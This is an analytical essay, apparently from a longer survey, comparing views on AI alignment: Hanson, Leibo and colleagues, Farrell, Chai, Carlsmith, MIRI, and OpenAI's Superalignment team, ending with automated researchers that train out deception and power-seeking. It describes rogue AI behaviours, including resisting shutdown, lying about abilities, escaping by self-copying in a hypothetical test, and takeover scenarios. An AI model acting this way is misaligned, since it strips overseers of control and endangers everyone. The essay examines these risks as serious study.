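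Aaronson was not especially pessimistic. He could imagine a good world in which humans and AIs changed together in tight feedback loops, even if people today would find it extremely strange. But he thought even a few per cent chance of a sudden jump in AI power justified serious work on preventing disaster.

### Law before shared values

Those retired humans would need something to stop more capable minds from taking their savings. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares them to somebody who has to retire abroad. A sensible emigrant would look for friends, low prices and protection from theft and violence, rather than for a country whose people answer a values survey as they would. Hanson argues that people should likewise want capable robots that obey the law. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans, he thinks humans could live comfortably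 off their property for a long time.

He suggests how to bring this about in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Humans and robots should live intermingled, so that many alliances of interest include some of each, and they should share institutions that treat the two as similarly as possible. Hanson does think people have reasons to fear strangers who grow rich, who might, for instance, outbid them for houses with a sea view or start wars. He mentions that when cars arrived, people who loved working with horses faced lower wages, but "the horses themselves did far worse", because most could not earn their keep.

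The horses are an awkward example for Hanson, because when the car arrived, property law settled disputes among humans but gave horses nothing to live on. Hanson answers that humans, unlike horses, own property and can save. That helps only as long as the most powerful parties keep recognising human owners, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson takes this too much for granted in a world where AIs have most of the hard power. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson by doubting that AIs would ever form a single side. The commenter observes that clever people could defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't because they have different interests. Different interests among AIs would make a united revolt less likely, but would give less protection if the AIs still agreed to divide up human property.

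Aaronson and Hanson's clearest disagreement was also about law and values. Aaronson thought no law would protect people from a powerful party with values fundamentally alien to theirs. He said that a Jewish person considering a return to Europe in the 1930s would have had to look at the culture as well as the laws, because the two change together. Hanson pointed to large companies, which he thinks serve the public because competition and law force them to. Aaronson answered that companies consist of people, whom others can hold responsible. Hanson said that the law makes them responsible, and could hold AIs responsible too.

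Someone still has to enforce that law. Courts can restrain a company because the state is stronger than the company and most officials want the law to work. If AIs came to do the work of judges and police, the law would restrain AIs only if enough of them valued upholding it. So Hanson's argument reduces the number of values that humans and AIs would need to share, but they would still need to share that one.

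*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that shared values might also bring benefits that law can't. A person benefits from trading with the world economy, but would benefit much more if its main goal were to please them. That would be an excellent outcome to hope for, but Hanson is mainly trying to avoid a war.

### The price of control

Hanson worries most that people will succeed in stopping change. In the past, societies that refused to change lost out to those that accepted it, because nobody ran the whole world. Anyone who wanted to direct the evolution of values would therefore need some form of global government, which he told Mowshowitz would bring enormous perils. Such a government couldn't control settlers around other stars, so it might keep humanity in the solar system to decay slowly. He prefers a civilisation that spreads,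 even if its values would seem very weird today. Mowshowitz broadly agreed about the perils, but would accept them to avoid an AI that destroyed everything good.

Hanson sees nuclear energy as a warning for AI. He thinks the public saw a nuclear future unusually clearly about fifty years ago and in effect voted against it, and that chatbots have now given people a similar glimpse of an AI future. If change has been good overall, he thinks "widespread ignorance of future change" is part of the reason. This defence of progress is uncomfortable because it relies on people not knowing what they are agreeing to.

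Hanson's objection is strongest against controlling values permanently. It applies much less to a temporary ban on one kind of system, which could leave families, religions and most technologies free to change. Hanson told Grace that a delay was unlikely to make much difference in the long run. It could still make a great difference to people alive now. He does support some cheap precautions: liability for AIs that suddenly improve themselves and cause harm, insurance against robots taking most jobs, and a requirement to train AIs inside secure operating systems. He fears a world that can never change again, and as Lantz notes, his opponents are also afraid of getting permanently stuck.

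### When a culture drifts the wrong way

Hanson has since become much more worried about human culture. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that modern norms change faster than they did a few centuries ago, vary less between societies and face much weaker selection. He exempts songs and technology, because people can easily try different versions of those side by side. Norms and markers of status are harder to vary among people who live together, so selection has to work on whole cultures. If that selection is too weak, norms may move away from what is adaptive, which Hanson calls cultural drift.

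Hanson thinks one result may be falling fertility, which would shrink the population and eventually bring innovation almost to a halt. He estimates that the remaining progress would equal a little over half a century's worth at earlier rates. Digital minds could replace the missing people if they arrived before that happened. They might also restore selection. People could copy them faster than the economy could grow, so unless regulators prevented it, their wages would soon fall to subsistence, just enough to keep them running. Groups with maladaptive cultures could then again die of poverty, disease or war.

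In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that people who won't let capitalism control more of human life will let it control much of the world of AIs. Competition there might then be strong enough to end cultural drift. He thinks this could fail if people love AIs enough to protect them from the market, or fear them enough to force them to copy human culture. He considers the second a neglected downside of AI safety work.

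These views fit badly with some of what Hanson said in 2023, when he told Mowshowitz that he didn't expect change to outrun the ability to adapt and that larger economies allow more variety. He now thinks that a large, closely connected world is losing its variety and may be failing to adapt. The two positions are compatible if he always trusted selection, which used to weed out changes that didn't work, rather than change itself. But then his assurance that AI values will change no more than human values would have changed anyway is less comforting, because he now believes that human values may be drifting towards decline.

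His complaint about partiality is also harder to defend. He criticises people who want to keep their descendants from changing in ways they dislike, yet he is alarmed by a change that many people have chosen, towards smaller families. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he asks how far anyone should trust the stories that the winners of cultural fights tell about their victories. That is a fair question, but it would also apply to the stories told by the winners of a competition among AIs.

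Hanson would reply that he judges cultures by whether they are adaptive, not by his own taste. A comment under his post on capitalism and drift shows that "adaptive" can mean several things. A culture may be adaptive because it spreads, or because its members have many surviving children. An AI may be adaptive because it earns its owner a profit and so gets copied. These meanings can conflict. The commenter notes that modern capitalist societies are rich but have few children, and suggests that the obvious adaptation for AI cultures would be to exclude humans. When Hanson told Mowshowitz that "we" would keep adapting, he meant whoever dominates the economy, which need not include any humans.

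Adaptive does not mean good in any of these senses. A tribe that massacred its neighbours and took their land might spread its customs effectively. A world of digital minds on subsistence wages could be highly adaptive and still be miserable for most of its inhabitants. Hanson says on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that adaptation has so far depended on "mass death and fragmentation", and he would like to find other ways to drive it.

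Being adaptive does matter, because values that nobody passes on can't do any good in the future. A culture that people want to preserve has to survive, support itself economically and attract new members. But many very different cultures could meet those conditions, and some would have no place for humans. Competition among AIs might rescue the economy from decline while people gradually lost their influence over it, and that would still be a recovery by Hanson's standard.

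## The case for managing disagreement instead of agreeing on one set of values

Hanson defends the open-ended view by looking far ahead. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, defend it by looking at people alive today, who disagree about religion, fairness and family life and show little sign of stopping. They think an AI system built to serve a single set of human values would take sides in these disagreements. They would rather learn from how societies keep the peace without agreeing.

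They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge quilt of many colours rather than getting a clearer view of something true and deep. In their version, the patches are communities with their own norms, and the stitches are courts, parliaments, customs and habits of compromise.

### The assumption they reject

Leibo and colleagues trace the search for one set of values to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This is the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free from bias and coercion. Disagreement would then be a kind of mistake that a sufficiently clever AI might help people correct.

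Their main example is "coherent extrapolated volition", a goal for AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, the AI would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky illustrates it with a story about religious fundamentalists who are about to finish the first superintelligence. They ask how they would argue against an atheist who had got there first and wanted to build in atheist values. In the end, both sides accept each other's arguments and neither imposes its morality. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues doubt that real disputes would end so neatly, because communities also differ over what makes an argument good. Some trust repeatable experiments, while others trust scripture or the wisdom of their elders.

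Leibo and colleagues deliberately call convergence an "axiom". Euclid's assumption about parallel lines gives the geometry of a flat surface, and mathematicians who replaced it found other consistent geometries. The researchers suspect that a theory of AI safety can likewise do without assuming convergence. They don't claim to have disproved it, but they point out that education, information and time to think have failed to end many deep disagreements.

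Suppose three children inherit a farm. One wants equal shares, one thinks the poorest should get the most, and one worked the land for twenty years and thinks that should count. They could agree on every fact about the farm and still disagree about how to divide it. They have to settle the matter this year, even if they might converge after a thousand years of perfect reflection. AI developers are in the same position, so it makes sense for them to plan for disagreement whether or not the axiom is true.

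### How norms keep the peace

Leibo and colleagues use "appropriateness" for the standards that tell people how to act in a given setting. Between strangers, these standards are mostly norms. Their definition of a norm has two parts:

- A sanction is any word or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a reminder about manners to a fine.
- A norm exists when people throughout a society, including strangers, encourage or discourage a behaviour by sanctions that they repeat because others have used them before.

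People can state some norms as rules, such as a ban on littering. They follow other norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, without being able to state them exactly.

A sanction also teaches people who merely hear about it. Someone who learns through gossip that a colleague's joke offended the office may never tell that joke. To put this formally, let $p(a \mid o, m)$ be the probability that a person takes action $a$ in situation $o$, given memories $m$. Let $m'$ be the same memories with one change, which is that somebody who took a similar action met with disapproval. In slightly simplified form, the person is sensitive to sanctions if

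$$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a \mid o, m).$$

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that a population with established norms will tend to keep them, and that newcomers will adopt them. The second conjecture assumes that newcomers recognise disapproval and that they make decisions much as everyone else does. How much of the theory applies to AI systems depends on whether they meet both conditions.

### One request, two communities

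Leibo and colleagues contrast a comedy-writing assistant for a religiously conservative country with one for a liberal country. The same contrast can arise within a single town. Suppose a comedy club and a parish youth theatre each run a writing assistant built on the same model, and a user of each asks for a short sketch in which a priest falls asleep while hearing confession.

The club's assistant writes the sketch, and the members ask for a ruder ending. The parish's assistant instead suggests a sketch about a priest who can't work his microphone, because many parishioners would think the original idea mocked a sacrament. Both responses are appropriate. A single assistant for everyone would probably write a sketch mild enough to bore the club, and it might still annoy the parish.

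The example also illustrates what Leibo and colleagues want from AI design. Each assistant needs information about where it is being used and whom it serves. Each community should be able to shape its own assistant through written rules and everyday approval and disapproval, and the assistant should keep learning as the community changes. They also want several overlapping authorities to share control. The club can allow rude jokes, but it can't remove the basic safeguards set by the underlying model's maker or exempt itself from the law.

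This differs from most work on "pluralistic alignment", which gathers the preferences of many people and tries to make one system represent them better. Leibo and colleagues prefer many systems under many authorities. They recognise that communities may neglect their assistants, since everyone benefits from a well-trained one but few people will bother to correct it. Some users may also corrupt an assistant on purpose, as a coordinated group did when it taught the chatbot Tay to speak offensively. They suggest checking which users are trustworthy teachers, and testing new norms before an assistant acts on them.

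### A technology more like print than a person

Leibo and colleagues treat AI systems as new participants in social life. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) instead see today's large models as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They think it is a mistake to see these models primarily as agents of any kind.

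In their view, a large model is a cultural technology, like writing or print, because it gives people access to what others have written, drawn or recorded. It is also a social technology, like a market or a bureaucracy, because it condenses what many people know into a form others can use. In Hayek's example, the price of tin did this for buyers who knew nothing about the mines. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application likewise draws on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

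Farrell and colleagues use "agent" to mean something that perceives a changing world and acts on it, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and forms new goals. They argue that large models don't do this and that making them bigger won't change that. People who see AI as an agent will ask what it wants and whether it will obey, while those who see it as a social technology will ask what its summaries leave out and who benefits.

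*AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), a follow-up essay, gives an example of such an omission. Nineteenth-century grain traders in Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators could mix enough good grain into a poor batch to sell it at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. The grades had no aims of their own, but they helped the elevator owners profit at the farmers' expense. An AI system that summarised public comments for a government could cause a similar problem, because such systems are good at finding common themes but poor at spotting the unusual comment that reveals a new problem.

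Farrell and Shalizi also don't expect better AI to remove politics from government. They mention an American work-relief agency that had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. More computing power could have helped the agency predict the effects of each policy, but not decide how much each goal mattered.

The history of social technologies supports the open-ended view. Print led to editors, peer review and libel laws, and markets led to deposit insurance and financial regulators. Farrell and colleagues stress that people had to work hard to create these institutions and then had to keep revising them.

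The comparison is persuasive for a model that answers questions, but less so for one that acts, which a library catalogue can't do. Farrell and colleagues accept that more agent-like systems could exist one day, but treat them as a separate subject. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But developers already build agents on top of such models, and the ones that attacked Hugging Face did damage whether or not they had motives of their own.

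### Institutions inside the machine

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies the same kind of thinking to the inside of an AI system. Chai compares two cities. One has no property rights or traffic laws, so police must watch every encounter and correct whatever goes wrong. In the other, clear rules make cooperation more worthwhile than conflict, and the police handle only the exceptions.

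Chai thinks developers are building the first city. They have people rank a model's outputs, then adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. This becomes harder as systems act on their own over thousands of steps, because nobody can check every step. The method also assumes that people's preferences are stable and consistent, which Chai doubts.

The alternative is to divide the system into modules that compete for computing resources. Chai has five: exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. Clear boundaries let people trace a failure to the module responsible. The designer decides which modules support or restrain one another, and a module that harms the others' work loses resources.

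For example, suppose the system could satisfy a user with little effort by inventing a plausible answer. The knowledge module would detect a conflict with its records and penalize the adaptation module for allowing the shortcut. The rules module would penalize the exploration module for making up the false content. Over many rounds, these penalties should make inventing answers a worse option for the system than working them out honestly.

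People would still decide which modules exist, adjust the rules between them from time to time, and watch constantly for signs of drift, such as the rules module losing nearly all its resources. Chai's maxim is "design for correctability, not for correctness". People must be able to see the system's state and detect its drift, and the system must respond when they change it. Chai regards this supervision as permanent.

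The invented answer illustrates the idea without testing it, and it shows a gap. The design discourages lying only when the lie disrupts the system's own work, so a system could keep accurate records for itself and still deceive its users. Chai acknowledges other limits. The modules might settle on bland answers that avoid every penalty, and no arrangement of modules can determine which values the designer should build in.

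Chai's proposal also needs systems that do not resist correction, which holders of the problem view have long asked for. People cannot keep correcting a system otherwise, and this has to be true before they start relying on it.

### Errors and unjust norms

Some disagreements, such as whether a bridge can carry a lorry, have a right answer that compromise can't change. Leibo and colleagues accept that better information and discussion may resolve some disputes, and they reserve conflict management for clashes between incompatible values. But they also largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, because they see standards of evidence as norms that vary between communities. This makes it hard for them to say who should sort disputes into the two kinds. The sorting matters because the question of whether a particular AI system would resist being switched off also has a right answer.

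Many people who work on alignment would add that they don't need everyone to agree about values in general, since almost nobody wants AI to kill everyone. Leibo and colleagues reply that even this goal is controversial, because people disagree about how much to spend on it rather than on, say, caring for the sick. In the later paper, they add that a worldwide safety effort would have to settle who pays and deal with countries or companies that enjoy the benefits without contributing. These are serious political obstacles, but disagreement about how much to spend on preventing a disaster doesn't make the danger a matter of opinion. Carlsmith's condition, that people avoid losing control to AIs, doesn't require them to share a religion or a theory of fairness either. Rejecting convergence therefore weakens Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal much more than it weakens the problem view in general.

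Norms can also keep the peace unjustly. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that many societies once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research that found women do more than their share of thankless tasks at work, and note that a norm against discussing politics can protect a dictator by hiding how unpopular he is.

Leibo and colleagues deny that their view amounts to "anything goes". Communities would have to respect limits set by the wider society, and some condemnations, such as those of war crimes, are widespread enough to help protect coexistence. They regard these condemnations as products of history that people have good practical reasons to defend. They see no single answer in hard cases, such as whether the maker of a model should stop an extremist network from using it for a chatbot that denies the Holocaust.

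They also hope that people will leave communities whose norms they dislike, though they concede that leaving may be too hard. Imagine that a girl in the parish theatre wants to write a sketch about a priest who covered up abuse. Other members disapprove, and the assistant learns from them to steer her towards something gentler. She could use the comedy club's assistant instead, but she would risk her place among her family and friends. The parish might look peaceful because she had given up. To protect her, the wider society would have to insist on some right to speak or to leave, even in communities that reject it. The arrangement therefore depends on at least some values that every community has to accept.

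### When disapproval has no force

Disapproval influences people partly because they need one another. A powerful AI system might fully understand that people disapproved of what it was doing and still carry on. In the earlier formula, adding the memory of disapproval would not change the probability of the action.

Leibo and colleagues are optimistic about present systems because the systems learn from human writing. In 2016, safety researchers worried about how to teach a cleaning robot to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray mobile phones. A language model can already tell them apart. That is real progress, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can learn a norm and still break it.

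Leibo and colleagues consider what would happen if AI systems could manipulate or ignore people's feedback. They say developers should build robust, decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when somebody tries to manipulate them. They also treat power-seeking AI as one case of the more general danger that a person, company or machine could gain enough power to dominate everyone else. They would rather strengthen the institutions that prevent this than try to remove the desire for power from every AI.

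Spreading power widely is a sensible precaution while many parties are roughly equal in strength. But Leibo and colleagues describe what the feedback mechanisms should achieve without explaining how to build them. Their proposal also allows thousands of community assistants to be built on one underlying model. The assistants might differ in their jokes and manners but share a hidden flaw, which could appear in all of them at once. Leibo and colleagues leave the basic safeguards to that model's maker, who would still have to make it safe before any community adapts it.

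## The case that alignment has definite success conditions

A company whose model many communities share has to decide when its basic safeguards are good enough. People who hold the problem view think the company should write down its standard before it sees any results. They also think the most important part of the standard is fairly easy to state, because it only has to describe some of the ways the future could go badly wrong, not what a good future looks like.

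### Failures that almost everyone would recognise

Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, such as resisting correction or shutdown, lying about its abilities, interfering with its own training, trying to escape from the computers it runs on, or acquiring money and access without authorization. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people and better-behaved AIs fail to stop rogue AIs from becoming the dominant actors on the planet. He describes the typical scenarios as flagrant. They involve violence, threats or gross manipulation, and nearly everyone watching would agree that something had gone horribly wrong, whatever their religion or politics.

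AIs wouldn't need to work together to take power from people. One of Hanson's defenders took comfort in the thought that AIs would never form a single side, but Carlsmith points out that humans became the dominant species without any single group of them taking over the world. AIs with different aims could go rogue separately and keep fighting one another while people lost all their power.

Some cases are less clear. Suppose a company's written rules for its model imply that the model should lie about its own safety when a terrorist questions it, and nobody at the company had thought of this. It is hard to say whether the company intended the lie. If the rules implied that the model should kill everyone in some odd situation, it clearly would not have intended that. Carlsmith thinks it is often enough to prevent behaviour that the designers would have firmly rejected after a little thought.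 He expects most borderline cases to matter less, since whatever makes it doubtful that an AI manipulated someone also tends to make its conduct less bad. But he accepts that a few could have enormous stakes. The assistant with a billion users may be one of those few, because its bedtime advice changes how a generation grows up even though no single piece of it is manipulative.

A company that sets a safety standard in advance also knows when to hold a model back and when it may release it. Suppose it tests a new model 10,000 times in a simulated office, and in 12 of the tests the model escapes by copying itself to an outside server. Staff who think of safety as work that never ends can promise to keep improving the model, but they could make that promise whatever the result. If the company had already said that it wouldn't release a model that escaped even once, it has to hold this one back.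 If a later version passes, the company may release it, and anyone who objects has to explain what is wrong with the standard. Popper similarly required his piecemeal engineer to state the results he expected before comparing them with the actual ones. The standard is only as good as the tests, though, because a model may behave differently after release.

### Safety, Benefits and three ways to succeed

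Carlsmith builds his definition from two goals. Safety means avoiding a loss of control. Benefits means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence, which might include curing diseases and ending poverty. The alignment problem arises because people who pursue Benefits may lose Safety.

The words "access" and "main" both make the second goal easier to reach. People have access if they could use the technology well, even if they don't. A dictator who could use it to cure cancer but prefers to build weapons has still achieved Benefits. "Main" means that people need only roughly the benefits superintelligence would bring, and they might get these without building superintelligent agents, which are systems that make and carry out plans. Carlsmith mentions as alternatives AIs that don't act as agents, large numbers of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than people, and humans with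 enhanced brains.

If people lose control, they have failed. If they keep it, the outcome depends on what they built and what they can safely do with it:

| Outcome | Have people built superintelligent agents? | Can they safely use the agents' main abilities? | Do they have the main benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | Does not apply | Only if they get them in another way |
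| Handling the problem | Yes | No | Only if they get them in another way |
| Solving the problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Carlsmith's terms, a laboratory that kept a superintelligence locked away and let it do only mathematics would be handling the alignment problem. If less dangerous AIs were meanwhile curing diseases, the outcome could still be what he calls a victory, or Safety with Benefits. He calls Safety without Benefits a "costly non-failure" and thinks people should accept it if they have to. People are currently avoiding the problem, since nobody has built a superintelligent agent.

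Even the standard in the last row is lower than many people would expect. Safe use means the AI performs as well as it would if it were trying its hardest to do the task in the way people want, and that it doesn't go rogue. It may behave well partly because it has no good opportunity to behave badly. People don't have to trust it with unlimited power.

Carlsmith cares most about the benefits that would help people through the arrival of advanced AI. A safe superintelligence could help design its successors, find ways to restrain reckless developers and advise on what to do next. He therefore treats solving the problem as an intermediate goal.

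### Five stricter standards

Some people want more than this. They ask for "safety at all scales", which means being able to continue safely to the most powerful AI that is physically possible. Carlsmith doesn't think people should plan for that now, because the first superintelligences could do most of the planning. If those systems tried their hardest and reported that they saw no safe way to go further, that would be bad news, but humans working alone wouldn't have found one either.

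"Fully competitive safety" adds that careful developers must be able to keep up with extremely reckless ones. Safety work takes time and money, which people in the field call the alignment tax, and this standard would require the tax to be almost zero. Carlsmith asks only that it be low enough, given the actual competition, to prevent a loss of control. For example, a company that needs three extra months for safety work can take that time if its nearest rival is six months behind, but perhaps not if the rival is two months behind. He also expects most rivals to fear a loss of control, so it may help to show them the evidence and share safety methods.

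Carlsmith's standard for solving the alignment problem requires neither "permanent safety", in which people never lose control to AI, nor "near-term safety", in which they keep control for, say, the first few decades after superintelligence arrives. A developer could meet his standard even if another developer's rogue AI was already at large, or if the developer who met it had too little power to make a difference. He wants to keep aligning a system separate from what people then do with it, partly because some ways of stabilising the world would involve frightening amounts of central control.

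That definition makes sense for an engineer who needs to know what to build, but much less as a condition for letting the world go ahead with advanced AI, since hardly anyone would call a problem solved if it was about to kill them. A government that used this definition would also have to ask what the least careful developers were doing.

Under "complete alignment", a superintelligence would fully share the values that people would hold after ideal reflection. The argument for requiring this is that nobody could contain or correct a superintelligence, and it would pursue its long-term goals to the extreme, so the future would be worth almost nothing unless those goals were exactly right. Carlsmith questions every step. He thinks people can probably limit what a superintelligence can do, that it could follow rules such as "don't lie" whatever its other goals were, and that people shouldn't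 give up on being able to switch it off. He also doubts that small errors in its values would make the future nearly worthless. His lower bar for success depends heavily on these doubts, especially the one about correction, because almost-right values might not be enough if nobody could correct a superintelligence.

### What Carlsmith leaves open

Calling a problem solved seems to imply that it won't come back. Carlsmith deliberately drops this implication because he thinks seeking permanent safety means trying to control the future too much. "It is not for us to solve the whole future," he writes, and he applies this even to indirect schemes for guaranteeing that later people or AIs will get things right. Trying to be secure forever would bring its own dangers, and people with superintelligent advisers should be better at judging how much control is wise. He wants those people, who may be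 today's people a few years older, to be able to get safe help.

Much of the open-ended view is compatible with this. Hanson objects to any power strong enough to stop values from changing, and Carlsmith isn't asking for one. Communities could go on disagreeing about religion and family life, as Leibo and colleagues expect, and each generation would still face problems that the previous one hadn't foreseen. The open-ended view becomes harder to defend mainly when it is applied to the first superintelligent agents. Its holders can treat those agents as one more experiment only if they can show that people would still be able to correct a failure.

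The definition also leaves out some of what worries people about cultural change. If people willingly put AIs in charge of companies, courts and armies, and the AIs never overstepped what their users and designers intended, that would not count as a loss of control, however badly it turned out. Carlsmith thinks discussions of alignment have too often conflated losing control with giving it up willingly. He is uneasy about giving it up too, because AIs may come to know what people want better than people do, and it will be tempting to leave more and more decisions to them. He would rather see AIs as honest and helpful assistants to people who are still trying to understand and steer the world, but his success conditions could be met even if people had stopped trying to do so.

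The success conditions could also be met at the AIs' expense. Carlsmith warns that if AIs have moral status, confining them, altering them and making them work without pay may be seriously wrong. He bets that it is better for people to know how to control AIs than not to, but he leaves open when they should use that knowledge. Deutsch would reject this bet for any AI that was a person.

### Other answers to "solved"

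The best-known proposal for complete alignment, Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is less final than it looks. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who gave him box A would be doing what he said but not what he wanted. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this distinction to all of humanity, and the AI would act where people's better-informed wishes agreed.

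The AI would have to be cautious when it was unclear what people would want. Yudkowsky names three warning signs: "spread", when nobody can predict what a person would want; "muddle", when the person's wishes contradict one another; and "distance", when it would be hard to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. All three should make the AI much slower to act than to refrain from acting. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky says that would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI should fail visibly and safely.

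Yudkowsky intended this procedure as an "initial dynamic", not a permanent way to run the world. Its purpose was "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". If people on reflection wanted a different system, or none, the AI should replace itself or shut down. The AI should leave the options open where humanity had not yet made up its mind. He complained that others who proposed moral principles for AI had never asked what would happen if the principles were wrong.

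So the proposal is compatible with values that keep changing, and Leibo and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to the hope that people's wishes would agree. The proposal's technical demands are a bigger difficulty. The procedure for changing course is inside the AI, so if the AI misread people's wishes, it might also misread their wish to stop it. Carlsmith would rather humans kept the ability to correct the system. Few researchers are working towards Yudkowsky's goal, according to *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, an overview of the futures that people in AI safety hope for.

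Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, no longer expects anyone to meet such a standard in time. He and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but within about three years he had concluded that such AI would be hard to align. After years of mathematical research, the institute's leaders grew pessimistic around 2020, and MIRI now says that its efforts failed. It turned to politics in 2023. It wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, for a length of time that depends on the state of human knowledge (MIRI, 2024).

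In Carlsmith's terms, MIRI wants the world to avoid the problem for now and would accept a costly non-failure. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* describes an uneasy alliance between people who say "don't build it yet" and people who say "don't build it ever", and MIRI's demand matches the first group's. An international halt would also apply to the reckless developers whom Carlsmith's definition leaves out.

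But the condition "until the alignment problem has been solved" leaves open who would decide that it had been, and on what evidence. If nobody could ever be satisfied, a halt on those terms would be permanent. How serious this objection is depends on how likely disaster is. A halt that lasted too long would deprive people of cures and wealth they might have had, but ending it too early could, if MIRI is right, kill everyone.

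In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a four-year deadline for solving the alignment of superintelligence, which would have fallen in July 2027. It set up a team for the work under the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. The Decoder reported that the team meant to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step.

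OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. That month, half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to the promised computing power. One of them said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 per cent, which could have meant 20 per cent every year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. Since the team never had the computing power it was promised, its end is poor evidence about whether four years would have been enough. It does suggest that a company can announce a date for solving alignment without committing to the work.

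### Is alignment nearly solved?

By early 2026, some researchers thought existing alignment methods might be good enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative work on alignment. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

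They had two main reasons. First, today's models start by learning from vast amounts of human writing, and pick up much of their understanding of human values from it. As recently as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values, because the most impressive systems then learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Second, progress has been gradual. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover, since no new model is likely to be so far ahead of the others that it could take over.

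His second reason for thinking the problem is easy, that nobody has to solve it all at once, comes from the open-ended view. The first reason has looked weaker since the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents' understanding didn't stop them.

Researchers at the laboratories are more cautious. Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode", because models aren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research said that methods for using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but that much of this would break down once models were far beyond human ability. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. According to a summary of a June 2026 interview by Reed (2026), he believes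 the companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI surpasses human level.

Both sides think alignment is probably possible, and neither claims that anyone has aligned a superintelligence. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple's revision reduced his estimate of the risk at most tenfold. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, also quoted by Transformer, says that companies must make their systems millions of times safer to match what people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they won't do it without regulation. A millionfold cut from a 5 per cent risk would leave one chance in twenty million. Someone could therefore accept all of Dalrymple's good news and still conclude that developers were nowhere near Russell's standard.

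### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

Work on Superalignment's plan to automate alignment research continued after the team ended. Leike took part in an experiment in which AI agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues described it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the idea to ten known faults in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, seeking power, revealing private information and obeying disguised harmful requests.

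For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent then tried again, using what all five had learned. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

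Chen and colleagues measured success on each test by the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that training had closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap. Each fault had between three and five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed, which is lower when results are uneven. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of only 0.43. If training had left the model no better on one test, the overall score would have been zero. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

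The agents reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also improved the models' results on a test the agents had not been told about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case.

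Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers don't regard this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The difference in cost may matter more in practice than the result, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150.

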